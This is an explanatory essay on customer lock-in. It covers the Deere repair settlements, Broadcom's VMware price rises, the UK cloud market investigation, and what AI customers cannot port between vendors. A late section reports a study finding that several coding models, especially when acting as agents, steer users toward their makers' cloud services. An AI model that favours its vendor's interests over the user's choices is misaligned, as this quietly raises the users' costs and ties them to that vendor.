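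Deere settled with the FTC and the states before trial on July 8, 2026, without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on whether the lock was illegal. Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, noted that the deal raised questions about why the Trump administration had not pursued a trial. Ferguson replied that farmers would get access now rather than at some unknown date after more litigation. In January 2025, he had voted against bringing the suit because it interrupted settlement talks.

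### What the proposed order requires

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) mainly requires Deere to offer every owner and independent repairer in the United States repair resources equivalent to those it gives its dealers. An appendix lists 27 capabilities, including clearing fault codes, replacing and reprogramming controllers, resetting electronic locks that prevent a repair, and overriding an emissions shutdown once the repair is under way. The order also lets owners search the troubleshooting advice that Deere's technical centre writes for dealers.

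Deere may charge for all this, by licence, subscription or sale, on what the order calls "Fair and Reasonable Terms". Seven factors determine what is fair:

- what dealers pay for similar items, after discounts
- Deere's own cost of preparing and distributing the tool
- what other manufacturers charge
- whether owners and independent repairers can afford it
- how Deere distributes it
- how much people use it
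- inflation

Ferguson singled out affordability as the factor that should stop Deere from offering a tool at a price its intended buyers can't afford. But the order sets no price or formula, and the factors can conflict. If every manufacturer charged a lot for its software, the third factor would support a high price and the fourth would count against it.

A different rule applies to new repair tools. Once more than 50 per cent of Deere's US dealer locations have a new tool, Deere must also offer it to owners and independents if it does much the same job as an existing tool or if a machine could not work to factory specifications without it. Below that level, Ferguson explained, a tool is probably still experimental. The threshold lets Deere test a tool with a few dealers first, but Deere could also keep a tool at half of its dealer locations for years without triggering the rule. The regulators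 can ask for extra compliance reports at any time, which would help them notice this, and Deere might still owe farmers the same capability under the general duty of parity.

Under the order, buyers of the tools get no title to Deere's intellectual property, and dealers can still have sales, record-keeping and cost-estimating software that nobody else gets. The order also does not cover information that never leaves the company. An engine supplier, which the public version calls only "Company A", must approve some kinds of access to its controllers, and Deere must make reasonable best efforts to obtain that approval. Other functions were due later in the year, with a final deadline of December 31, 2026. These included the ability to reprogram a machine offline, which matters on farms with poor internet coverage.

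The FTC and the five states enforce the order. They can inspect Deere's records on five days' notice, and they can prove a violation by showing that it is more likely than not, a lower standard than US courts usually apply to contempt. Deere must report every 60 days until all the promised tools are out, and every year after that. It must also pass on complaints that dealers retaliated against farmers who did their own repairs. The order gives farmers no new right to sue. Their position is much like that of the households with the regulated power company, who have real control over prices but exercise it through an official.

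The order has the force of law only once Judge Johnston signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July 2026, and *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* (Tallahatchie News) reported in early August that the judge had not yet approved the deal. Deere has agreed to comply while it waits for his decision.

### The $99 million class settlement

In April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action brought by farmers. Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on May 18, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's memo *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. The settlement also commits Deere to provide repair tools on terms similar to those in the FTC's order.

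The settlement money goes to people who paid a dealer to repair large Deere equipment between January 2018 and May 2026. Lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses, which leaves about $48 million before administration costs. Farm Action, a group that campaigns against concentration in farming, puts the number of people covered at more than 200,000 in *John Deere Settlement* (2026). If all of them claimed and received equal shares, each would get less than $240, but actual payments depend on how many hours of dealer labour each claimant paid for. Farm Action objects that spending on parts does not count towards the payment, although those who stay in the settlement also give up claims about parts.

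Much of the settlement's claimed value lies in the tools. *John Deere $99 Million Equipment Repair Claims Settlement* (Gendron, 2026) reports a valuation of between $293.9 million and $648 million for them. The tools provision overlaps heavily with what the FTC's order would require, so adding the two settlements together would count many of the same benefits twice. In *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out* (Johnson, 2026), a repair advocate recommended opting out because the payout was small and farmers who accepted it would give up the right to sue over similar problems later.

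The payment records have also been disputed. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, checked the records for his own farm and 12 others, and alleged that invoices were missing, that some entries appeared twice, and that some farmers had repairs listed for machines they had already sold. He asked the court to suspend the settlement deadlines, according to Martin's *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (2026). Johnston rejected the request, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, published on December 7, 2026. The settlement still needed final approval at that point, and Johnston had scheduled a hearing on its fairness for January 19, 2027.

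### What a repair tool gives back

Farmers already have the main tool that both settlements rely on, Operations Center PRO Service, which lets owners reprogram Deere controllers. Deere launched it on July 31, 2025, six months after the FTC sued (John Deere, 2025). When a journalist asked whether the lawsuits had prompted the launch, Caldwell described it as consistent with the company's long-standing approach. AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?* gives the price as $195 per tractor a year, or $1,950 for a farm with ten machines. The Bullvine put a basic dealer visit at around $700, so the subscription for one machine pays for itself if it prevents a single visit.

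Thousands of customers were using the tool by 2026, many daily at busy times of the year. They are probably a small share of the 200,000 or more people in the class action, though the class covers more than eight years of repairs and many farmers prefer to leave electronics to a dealer. Low use would be more worrying if people who tried the tool still had to call a dealer.

The equipment dealer AgPro Companies' *John Deere Operations Center PRO Service* lists several forage harvesters and construction machines that PRO Service cannot reprogram because their controllers come from another manufacturer, Liebherr. AgWeb's *John Deere PRO Service* reported that Willie Cade, a repair campaigner, acknowledged that Deere might be changing course a little but wanted it to reverse course completely. Farmers also still depend on Deere's decisions about its software. PRO Service replaced the customer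 version of Service ADVISOR, which Deere planned to phase out within a year, so farmers who had learned the old program had to move to the new one.

The biggest change is that farmers and independent mechanics with the right subscription can now finish jobs that once required a dealer's authorised technician. This matters even to farmers who never use the software, because a dealer whose customers have an alternative has more reason to respond promptly. To leave Deere altogether, a farmer would still have to sell the tractor and perhaps replace the implements and data systems that work with it.

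She can also see more than before, including live readings, fault codes and technical manuals, but she cannot read the program that determines when to cut the engine's power. Her new ability to repair is also limited, because the order defines a repair as a return to factory specifications. If she wants the tractor to work differently from the way Deere designed it, she still has only the copyright exemption and no tool to make the change.

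The settlements help least with her ability to refuse. The order requires Deere to give owners access to software updates, but it doesn't give them a right to keep an older version or restrict Deere's power to alter or disable a machine remotely. She still starts from a stronger position than the hospital group, because her tractor and its software are in the shed, where a repair tool can reach them, while the triage model runs on the vendor's computers.

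The proposed order would expire ten years after Johnston signs it, although he could extend it if Deere broke the terms. Tractors and combines often last longer than that. A farmer who bought a new combine in 2026 could still be running it in 2040, when Deere might again decide whether she could have the repair software and at what price.

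## Enterprise software: what vendors do once customers are committed

Business software customers rarely have a natural moment to leave, because the vendor keeps updating the software and the customer keeps building on top of it. By contrast, a farmer who dislikes Deere's terms can buy another make when her tractor wears out.

In a large shop chain, for example, the tills report every sale to the stock system, the warehouse gets its orders from it, and the accountants have spent years writing spreadsheets that use its nightly reports. Each connection may have cost little to build, but to replace the stock system the chain has to find and redo all of them, including the ones nobody wrote down. Its records are also in a format the vendor designed. Copying them may be easy, but a rival's program would have to interpret code 7 as a returned item in records from 2019 onward and as a damaged item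 in earlier ones.

Greenstein's study of federal mainframe purchases was an early attempt to measure how much a customer's existing machines affect its next choice of vendor. Greenstein treated each purchase as a choice among competing vendors and tested whether the machines an agency already had helped predict its decision. Agencies tended to stay with their existing vendor. Compatibility between old and new machines also mattered, perhaps because agencies wanted to avoid rewriting their programs.

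The study measured whether buyers stayed but not how vendors treated them afterwards. Many vendors serve customers who stay well. The best-known recent exception is the software company VMware, which many of its customers say stopped doing so.

### New terms for VMware's customers

VMware makes virtualisation software, which lets one physical server run many virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. A large company may have thousands of them, and its engineers use VMware's tools to start them, move them and back them up. Almost everything else the company runs depends on this software.

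Broadcom, an American chipmaker, completed its $61 billion purchase of VMware in late 2023. According to CISPE (2025), a trade association of European cloud providers, Broadcom borrowed about $28.4 billion for the deal and took over another $8 billion of VMware's debt. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had publicly committed to raising VMware's yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) from no more than about $5 billion to $8.5 billion within three years. That required growth of at least 70 per cent, while CISPE put the market's growth at 5 to 8 per cent a year, or at most 26 per cent over three years.

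CISPE concluded that the money could realistically come only from locked-in customers. This is a little overstated, since a new owner can also cut costs, but heavy debt and an ambitious profit target both give a vendor reason to extract more money from existing customers rather than seek new ones.

Broadcom then stopped selling perpetual licences. A perpetual licence lets a customer pay once and use the program indefinitely, usually with a separate fee for support, including updates and security fixes. Broadcom sold subscriptions instead and combined products into bundles, so a customer who wanted one product had to pay for several. Cloud providers could also no longer pay monthly for what they actually used and had to commit for three years, according to the European Cloud Competition Observatory's *2nd ECCO Report on Broadcom* (2025). The observatory is made up of CISPE's members, so the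 report comes from a complainant.

Customers who already had perpetual licences could lawfully keep using the software. But Broadcom no longer sold support for it separately, and without support any security flaw discovered later would go unpatched. A company can accept that risk for a few months in a minor program, such as one that prints name badges, but it can hardly do so in the software that runs its tills.

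The reported price rises vary widely. CISPE members told the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, of increases between 800 and 1,500 per cent, and the American telephone company AT&T reported about 1,050 per cent. The British supermarket chain Tesco, which is suing Broadcom, alleges a smaller rise, reported as 237 per cent in IT Pro's *Tesco is taking Broadcom to court* and around 175 per cent in The Next Web's *Tesco is migrating 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom*.

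| Who reported the rise | Reported rise | New price if the old one was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CISPE members | 800–1,500% | 900–1,600 |
| AT&T | 1,050% | 1,150 |
| Tesco, according to IT Pro | 237% | 337 |
| Tesco, according to The Next Web | 175% | 275 |

Every figure in the table comes from a customer or a complainant, and those with the steepest increases have the most reason to speak up. Some customers also paid less than these figures suggest. The observatory itself reports that Broadcom typically took 30 to 50 per cent off the increase for firms that agreed to a fixed three-year contract. If the price would otherwise have risen from 100 to 1,100, such a firm would pay between 600 and 800. That is still six to eight times the old price, and the firm gives up its freedom to leave for three years.

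Broadcom rejects the accusations. It told Reuters that CISPE misrepresents the market and is funded by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Foo, *Five cloud business groups urge EU interim measures against Broadcom*, July 2026). It also said it was investing significantly in its European partners and helping them offer alternatives to the hyperscalers. Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with VMware's partners, are associate members of CISPE, so its figures deserve some caution. Broadcom's objection applies less to the four business groups from Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands that joined CISPE's campaign in July 2026. Belgium's Beltug, for example, represents companies that buy digital services.

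### Complaints to Brussels

The German group, VOICE, had already complained to the European Commission in May 2025. The same year, CISPE asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the purchase. CISPE argues that the Commission never examined the risk of large price rises, even though Broadcom had made its profit target public.

In January 2026 Broadcom signalled that it would end its European partner programme, under which cloud providers sold VMware-based services to their customers. CISPE (2026) claimed that only a tiny, hand-picked minority of providers could continue. It filed a competition complaint on March 19 and asked the European Commission to suspend the change during its investigation. The July letter repeated that request and proposed a transition period of at least three years.

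Closing the programme affected companies that had never signed anything with Broadcom. A small accountancy firm might rent its servers from a local provider that runs VMware. If the provider loses its place in the programme, the firm may have to move elsewhere, even if both would prefer to continue. The firm would have had little reason to examine the provider's contract with VMware when choosing it.

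CISPE also reported that many businesses depended so heavily on VMware that they feared retaliation if they complained. It gave no count, and the claim is hard to check because frightened customers don't come forward. If the claim is true, it qualifies Hirschman's account of voice, because a customer who cannot leave has more need to complain but also more to lose if the vendor retaliates. Customers can avoid some of this risk by complaining through a trade association, which puts its own name on the complaint instead of theirs.

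### How long it takes to leave

In 2021 Tesco bought perpetual VMware licences with support until 2026 and an option to extend that support for four years. Tesco says that after Broadcom bought VMware, Broadcom refused to keep supporting the software unless Tesco took out a subscription. The subscription package cost £15 million more than the previous deal and included software for which Tesco believes it already has a perpetual licence. Tesco sued Broadcom and the reseller Computacenter for at least £100 million, and Computacenter has since brought its own claim against Broadcom. The software hosts about 40,000 server workloads (programs and services that run on virtual machines) and connects to the tills in Tesco's shops.

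Tesco accuses Broadcom of abusing a dominant position. Broadcom disputes that VMware is dominant, according to Saran (2026, *Nationwide bets on VCF as Broadcom responds to Tesco*). Dominance matters in law because competition rules on abuse apply only to dominant firms. It matters less to Tesco's practical position, since a vendor can lock in customers without being a monopoly.

Tesco began moving off VMware in April 2025 without waiting for the court, and expects to finish by the end of 2027, according to Saran (2026) in *Tesco offloads VMware and CA software as Broadcom case rolls on*. The move would take more than two and a half years, even though Tesco has its own engineers and a large budget. Meanwhile, it pays outside firms to support the VMware software, and it complains in its court filing that the replacements do less. *Tesco eyes open source VMware alternative amid long-running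 spat* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Tesco was still advertising for a manager to move its "edge" systems, which run close to where the company uses them, from VMware to a free alternative called Proxmox.

A vendor can earn a good deal during such a delay. Suppose a customer pays 100 a year, the vendor triples the price, and the customer immediately starts a move that takes 32 months. If it pays the full new price throughout, it will pay about 530 more than it would have at the old price. Tesco avoided some of this cost by hiring outside support, which was possible only because it already had perpetual licences. A customer whose subscription has run out has no right to keep using the software.

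Smaller companies have had a harder time. According to the observatory, only one CISPE member had left VMware completely by May 2025. The move took several months and involved all 400 of the company's employees. Even if they spent only a tenth of their time on it for four months, that would be more than 13 years of work for one person. The company had to leave because the new prices threatened its survival, and it was able to because its workloads happened to suit an open-source replacement. The other members accepted Broadcom's terms, though most then changed their systems to rely less on VMware.

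There are no equally good figures for how many customers are leaving worldwide. IT Pro's *CISPE vs Broadcom continues, but this time it’s bringing friends* cites a survey in which 86 per cent of respondents planned to reduce their dependence on VMware. The article does not say who ran the survey, and companies that sell replacements have an interest in such results. In June 2026, for instance, the computer maker HPE was offering VMware's customers a free year of its own product. A company could also reduce its dependence by moving only a tenth of its servers, and it would still have to renew its contract for the rest.

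Some customers are staying by choice. The Nationwide building society extended its contract for Broadcom's main bundle in 2026. A company that uses most of the products in a bundle may get good value from it, and the complaints come mainly from customers who wanted only one or two.

### The UK's cloud investigation

VMware might be an extreme case, so evidence from a whole market is useful. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating cloud services, through which companies rent computing power and storage instead of buying their own servers. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google, in third place, had 5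 to 10 per cent.

Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, and customers told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that they valued the providers' quality and innovation. But the authority also found that many customers thought the costs of switching, or of using several providers, outweighed the benefits.

One of those costs was the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. The fees most affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Customers also faced technical obstacles. The providers' services have different features and interfaces, staff who know one cloud cannot easily work with another, and data takes time to travel between them.

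The CMA objected to only some of the practices that tie customers to a provider. It found no present harm to competition from discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, or from the free credits that providers use to attract new business.

Its finding about Microsoft shows how dependence on one product can influence the choice of another. Many companies cannot or will not give up Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server. These programs can run on AWS or Google's cloud, but Microsoft charged those two rivals more for some of them than it charged some of its own cloud customers. A company that prefers Google's cloud might therefore still choose Microsoft's because its existing software costs less there.

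### Free transfers, but no binding rules

The CMA's investigators imposed no remedies but recommended that the authority consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to set binding rules for each company. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for the time being, after both companies offered voluntary changes.

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out commitments by Microsoft and AWS. UK customers who switch, even if they move only one service, pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost for moving data between them. Both companies agreed to write these terms into their UK contracts and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Some of the changes extend existing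 EU legal requirements to the UK.

These promises remove a charge that was hard to justify, but that charge was only part of the cost of switching. If leaving a cloud provider took as long as Tesco's migration, the free period of 180 days would cover less than a fifth of it. The customer could save the free period for the months when it transfers most of its data, but it would still have to pay to rewrite software and retrain staff. The CMA accepted that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

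*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggested that the decision would prompt questions about whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. The CMA answers that voluntary changes take effect sooner and that it can still open a formal investigation. Customers do benefit sooner, and the new contract terms give them rights of their own. But the CMA cannot enforce a voluntary promise, so its influence depends on the companies believing it might still act.

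In October 2026 the CMA concluded that the two companies could do more (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The following month it began asking cloud developers how they use identity and access management, which controls who may use which service, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Free data transfers do not help customers move either of these parts of their set-up.

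The CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May, partly because the company's licensing practices had not changed materially by March. On October 16 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for this software, which more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026). It published the responses to its proposal on December 2 and must decide by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

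Designation would not mean that Microsoft had done anything wrong. It would also not change the company's prices or terms by itself, because the CMA would have to design and consult on each new requirement. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the CMA's plans for possible further work include cloud licensing, compatibility with rival products, AI features and security software. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began the original study of cloud services in October 2022. More than four years later, customers could move their data for free, but the CMA had set no binding rules for any cloud provider.

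### Can AI make it easier to leave?

AI may reduce switching costs sooner than regulators do. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, can now do much of the work that makes a migration expensive. By October 2026, hobbyists were using them to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). People had also used AI to write mostly working copies of Microsoft Office and Adobe programs.

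A company that kept an old business system because it couldn't afford to rewrite 3,000 reports may now find that an agent can translate them in days. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, "at least to a degree". It also noted that cloud companies offer their own migration agents. So far these mainly move customers from in-house servers to the cloud, but the CMA expects similar agents to help with switching between clouds later.

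*Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that games are an especially favourable case because an agent can automatically compare its work with the original program and correct it until the two match. A company can do something similar by running its old and new systems side by side on the same orders. But it needs a working, licensed copy of the old system throughout the comparison, and the test covers only situations that arise during that time, so a three-month trial in the autumn would not reveal a special rule for leap years.

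A copy of a vendor's program that mostly works is not good enough for a business. A student can put up with a copy of Excel that gets a few rare functions wrong, but a bank would first have to find out which of its spreadsheets use those functions. Copying a vendor's program is also legally risky, since many licences forbid reverse engineering. Most migrations avoid that problem because the customer buys a replacement from another vendor and rewrites its own reports and connections.

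Suppose leaving a vendor costs a company 100: 60 to rewrite and test software, 15 to retrain staff, 15 to run both systems for a while, and 10 for termination fees and new safety or security approvals. If agents reduce the cost of rewriting and testing from 60 to 15, the total falls to 55. The amount the vendor can overcharge before the company leaves then falls from almost 100 to almost 55. The company therefore gains even if it stays, provided the vendor knows that leaving has become cheaper.

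The other 40 barely changes in this example, because it consists of things that better code cannot replace. An agent cannot release a customer from a three-year contract, make nurses familiar with a new screen, or move data that the old vendor refuses to hand over. It also cannot approve its own work. According to the observatory's report, only VMware's software was certified for certain uses, including some databases from the German software company SAP. A replacement might work perfectly and still be unusable there until SAP had tested it.

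AI can also tie customers more closely to their existing vendor. Microsoft is building its Copilot assistant into the office programs that companies already use, and the CMA wants customers to be able to choose a rival's assistant instead. If an assistant works well partly because it can search ten years of a company's email and documents, the company has another reason to stay with the vendor that stores them.

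A company that uses an AI agent to move off old software may come to rely on the agent. If nobody on its staff has read the new code, the company will probably need AI to maintain it. But the company has the code and can later give the same files to another vendor's agent. A company that has spent years adapting an AI service to its work may have no such files to take to another vendor.

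## Proprietary data: what AI customers cannot take with them, and how often they leave

Farmers had trouble taking their data elsewhere before most AI customers did. Sensors on a new tractor or combine record what the machine does in each part of a field, and the machine uploads the readings to its manufacturer. Wanstreet's several-year-old opinion essay, *America's Farmers Are Becoming Prisoners to Agriculture's Technological Revolution*, described how manufacturers combine these readings with weather reports and other records to produce "prescriptions" for where and when to plant and how much seed and fertiliser to use.

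Suppose a farmer who has used such a service for six years buys her next tractor from another manufacturer. She can bring her field boundaries and seed records because she made them herself. The readings from her old tractor are stored on the first manufacturer's computers, so she needs a way to export them and a new service that can read the file. She cannot bring the program that generated the prescriptions. If it was also trained on data from thousands of other farms, nobody could rebuild it from her data alone.

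Wanstreet wrote that farmers would find these platforms almost impossible to leave, but gave no figures for how many had tried. The American Farm Bureau Federation had helped write non-binding principles on who owns farm data and whether farmers can move it, and Deere signed them early. Michael Sykuta of the University of Missouri thought the principles might obscure farmers' rights more than protect them, because the terms that counted were in hard-to-follow licence agreements.

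An AI service has similar layers of data. The hospital group supplies patient notes and letters. The vendor derives further data from the group's use of the service, such as a log of the rankings that nurses overruled. The vendor also creates model artefacts as it adapts the service to the group, including a fine-tuned model, a search index and stored memory. The group normally has its own copy of the notes and letters, but it may have no copy of the log or the artefacts.

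Vendors have good reason to want the log. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, counts customers' past conversations and corrections among the advantages of established AI companies, because a company gets this data by running the service and rivals cannot buy it. Companies that use AI to write software reveal even more. They show the vendor their requirements, business logic and source code, according to Klotz (2026) in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*.

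The boundary between supplied and derived data is unclear. A nurse who moves a patient up the list has supplied a medical judgement, but if she does it in the vendor's software, the vendor may have the only record of it. The group cannot use that record with another vendor until it has a copy, regardless of who legally owns the record.

### Why a copy may be useless elsewhere

Vendors of closed models (those with unpublished weights) normally keep a customer's fine-tuned weights on their own servers. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so a customer who downloaded the result would have the vendor's whole product. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, if one layer of the model is a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers.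 LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*.

A vendor could hand over *A* and *B* without giving away its model, but they would be of little use to the hospital group because they describe changes to weights the group does not have. They could be added to another company's model only if its tables were the same size, and even then they would change weights that have different functions. The group can reuse the notes and letters on which the vendor trained the model, but it would have to pay for new training and test the result again.

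Search indexes have a similar problem. To search by meaning rather than exact words, an AI service turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A simple model might use two numbers, the first for how much a text is about the heart and the second for how much it is about bones. A note on angina becomes (0.9, 0.1), a note on a broken wrist becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a search for "chest pain" becomes (1, 0). The program scores each note by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the search and adding the results. The angina note scores 0.9 and the wrist note 0.1, so the angina note comes first.

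Another vendor's model may be just as good but put bones first and the heart second. It would turn "chest pain" into (0, 1), and a search of the old index would put the broken wrist at the top. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom have such clear meanings, and two models may produce lists of different lengths. So the group has to make a new index with the new model.

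The group can rebuild the index cheaply if it still has the original texts. AI vendors charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If the group has 10 million notes of 500 tokens each, and a vendor charges 10 cents per million tokens for embeddings, the new index costs $500. Checking that doctors still find the right cases would cost far more.

Stored memory is often ordinary text, such as a note that one consultant wants summaries under 100 words. The group may be able to export these notes, but the old product also determined when the model saw each one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists stored memory and search indexes on a vendor's servers among the things that make leaving more expensive, and adds that these costs can grow even while the price of tokens falls.

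The group's scan-booking agent also needs instructions, a description of each program it may use, and permission to use it. Many vendors support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, which reduces the work of moving. But products still handle logins and permissions differently, and a hospital would want to approve every permission again. Agents also produce plans and working notes that they later overwrite (Schieferdecker, 2026, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*), so some of this material no longer exists by the time a customer decides to leave.

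Customers cannot read some of the data their agents produce. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Taboga notes that vendors withhold or summarise it, which makes their models harder to copy. Some vendors return the reasoning only in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. No other vendor's model can use the block. If the group changed models while an agent was halfway through booking a scan, the new model would receive the messages and test results but not the reasoning, and might repeat some of the work. In a planned move, the group can let running tasks finish first, so encryption hinders inspecting an agent more than replacing it.

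### Moving a prompt

Customers can easily copy their prompts, the written instructions they give a model. But engineers adjust prompts to suit one model, sometimes over months, and they may work less well with another. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, suggest that this tuning is one reason customers stay with a model when a cheaper one would be adequate.

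The loss depends on the task and on both models, so the group would not know about it without measuring it. It could test both models on 1,000 past patients whose urgency senior doctors agree on. Suppose the old model ranks 940 of them correctly, and the new model ranks 890 correctly with the same prompt and 950 after engineers rewrite the prompt. The group would lose 50 correct rankings on the first day and recover them with a few weeks of work.

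A customer with its own tests may also find that it should have moved earlier. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally built its product on OpenAI's models alone. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that when Harvey tested other models on legal tasks, seven beat its original system, including three from companies other than OpenAI. Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now sends different tasks to different companies' models.

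### Output the customer may not train on

After three years, the hospital group may have hundreds of thousands of summaries that the old model wrote and doctors checked. These would make good training examples for a replacement, but closed-model vendors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. The group may therefore not be free to train on the summaries even if it owns them, as OpenAI's customers owned their output under its May 2025 terms.

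The vendors' main concern is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Taboga writes that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation is disputed. A hospital that builds a triage model for its own use is not trying to copy Claude, and depending on the wording of the contract, its model may not count as a competitor. A cautious legal department may still not allow it.

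Even with permission, imitation works better for some tasks than for others. Taboga explains that a model trained to copy another's successful work has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has an independent chance *ε* of making a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With a 1 per cent chance per step, that is 1 per cent for a single ranking but about 26 per cent for an agent that takes 30 steps to book a scan. The group could probably train a passable copy of its triage model more easily than a copy of its agent.

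### What the hospital group could take

The group's actual position would depend on its contract, but for a typical service in which the vendor runs a closed model it might look like this:

| What has built up | Can the group take a copy? | What it must do at a new vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Patient notes and letters | Yes, from its own records | Connect the new service to them |
| Nurses' corrections | Only if it logged them or the vendor exports them | Use them to test and train the new model |
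| Fine-tuned triage model | No | Train and test another |
| Search index | Perhaps | Rebuild it from the original texts |
| Stored memory | Perhaps, as text | Adapt it or start again |
| Scan-booking agent | The instructions, but not the permissions | Reconnect it and approve its access |
| Prompts | Yes | Test and rewrite them |
| The old model's summaries | Yes | Check the contract before training on them |

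Most of these can be replaced with money and time, but the corrections may not be. If the vendor keeps the only record of them, the group cannot recreate three years of nurses' judgements, because the patients have gone home and nobody remembers how they looked when they arrived. If the group had saved each correction in its own system from the first day, it would now have a useful record to bring to any new vendor.

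### Code that favours its maker's services

A coding agent makes many small choices that its user may never look at. If a hospital asks for a program that passes messages between two systems, the agent has to pick a messaging service, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell one. Some companies that sell such services also make coding models. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models favor their makers' services.

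The researchers prepared 20 scenarios, such as translating text or storing files, in which several companies offered comparable services. Each scenario had four programming tasks, each worded in three ways. Thirteen models attempted every version five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code. Ten of the models came from Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI. The researchers grouped OpenAI with its partner Microsoft. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known tie to any of the services and served as controls.

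The controls were necessary because any model might often choose a popular service. If Amazon's model picked Amazon 50 per cent of the time and the controls picked it 40 per cent, the researchers would count only the 10-percentage-point difference as bias.

Six of the ten models favoured their makers' services by a statistically significant margin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro with 12.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini with 7.9. One of the three wordings listed the available services, but this did not reliably reduce the bias.

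The bias was usually larger when the models worked as agents and wrote whole ten-file programs. It rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slight bias against Google's services in the short tasks, but a bias of 16.3 points towards them when it worked as an agent.

The company an agent chose for the first file also tended to be used in later files. Four of the ten files did jobs unrelated to the first, so the agent could have used any company's services for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file about three-quarters of the time, and when it did, Google's share in the four unrelated files was about 90 per cent. Some of this is sensible, since a program that uses one company's services is easier to manage. But after the same first choice, four of the five models that the researchers could compare with controls stayed with their maker's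 services more than the controls did, by 30 to 47 percentage points.

Catal and colleagues did not investigate why the models behaved this way or measure how much it would cost to replace the chosen services later. Their results are not evidence that any company intended the behavior. The services were comparable but not identical, so there may sometimes have been good technical reasons for a model's choice. The study did not test any Anthropic models, and newer models may behave differently.

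Customers can avoid much of this by choosing for themselves. When the researchers specified a company for the first file, the later files mostly used that company too, and did so more consistently when it was the model's own maker. But the hospital group would need someone who knows there is a choice to make. Otherwise it might use an AI agent to move off an old database and later find that its new one belongs to the AI vendor it wants to leave.

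### Paying more does not prove lock-in

The best-known evidence that AI customers are stuck with their vendors comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80 per cent of its tokens and earned more than 95 per cent of the revenue from May to September 2025. That summer, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens. Open-weight models cost $0.23 and scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science.

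Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on the tests. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on the science test and cost $0.18, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had switched whenever an open-weight model was cheaper and did better on the tests. This estimate is rough because OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market.

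Switching costs are only one of ten possible explanations that Nagle and Yue list for the $24.8 billion, so the figure does not measure lock-in alone. The tests may not measure qualities that matter at work, such as reliability. Companies may want a large vendor they can hold responsible, or may not have noticed that a cheaper model exists. Nagle and Yue could not tell from their data which explanations mattered most.

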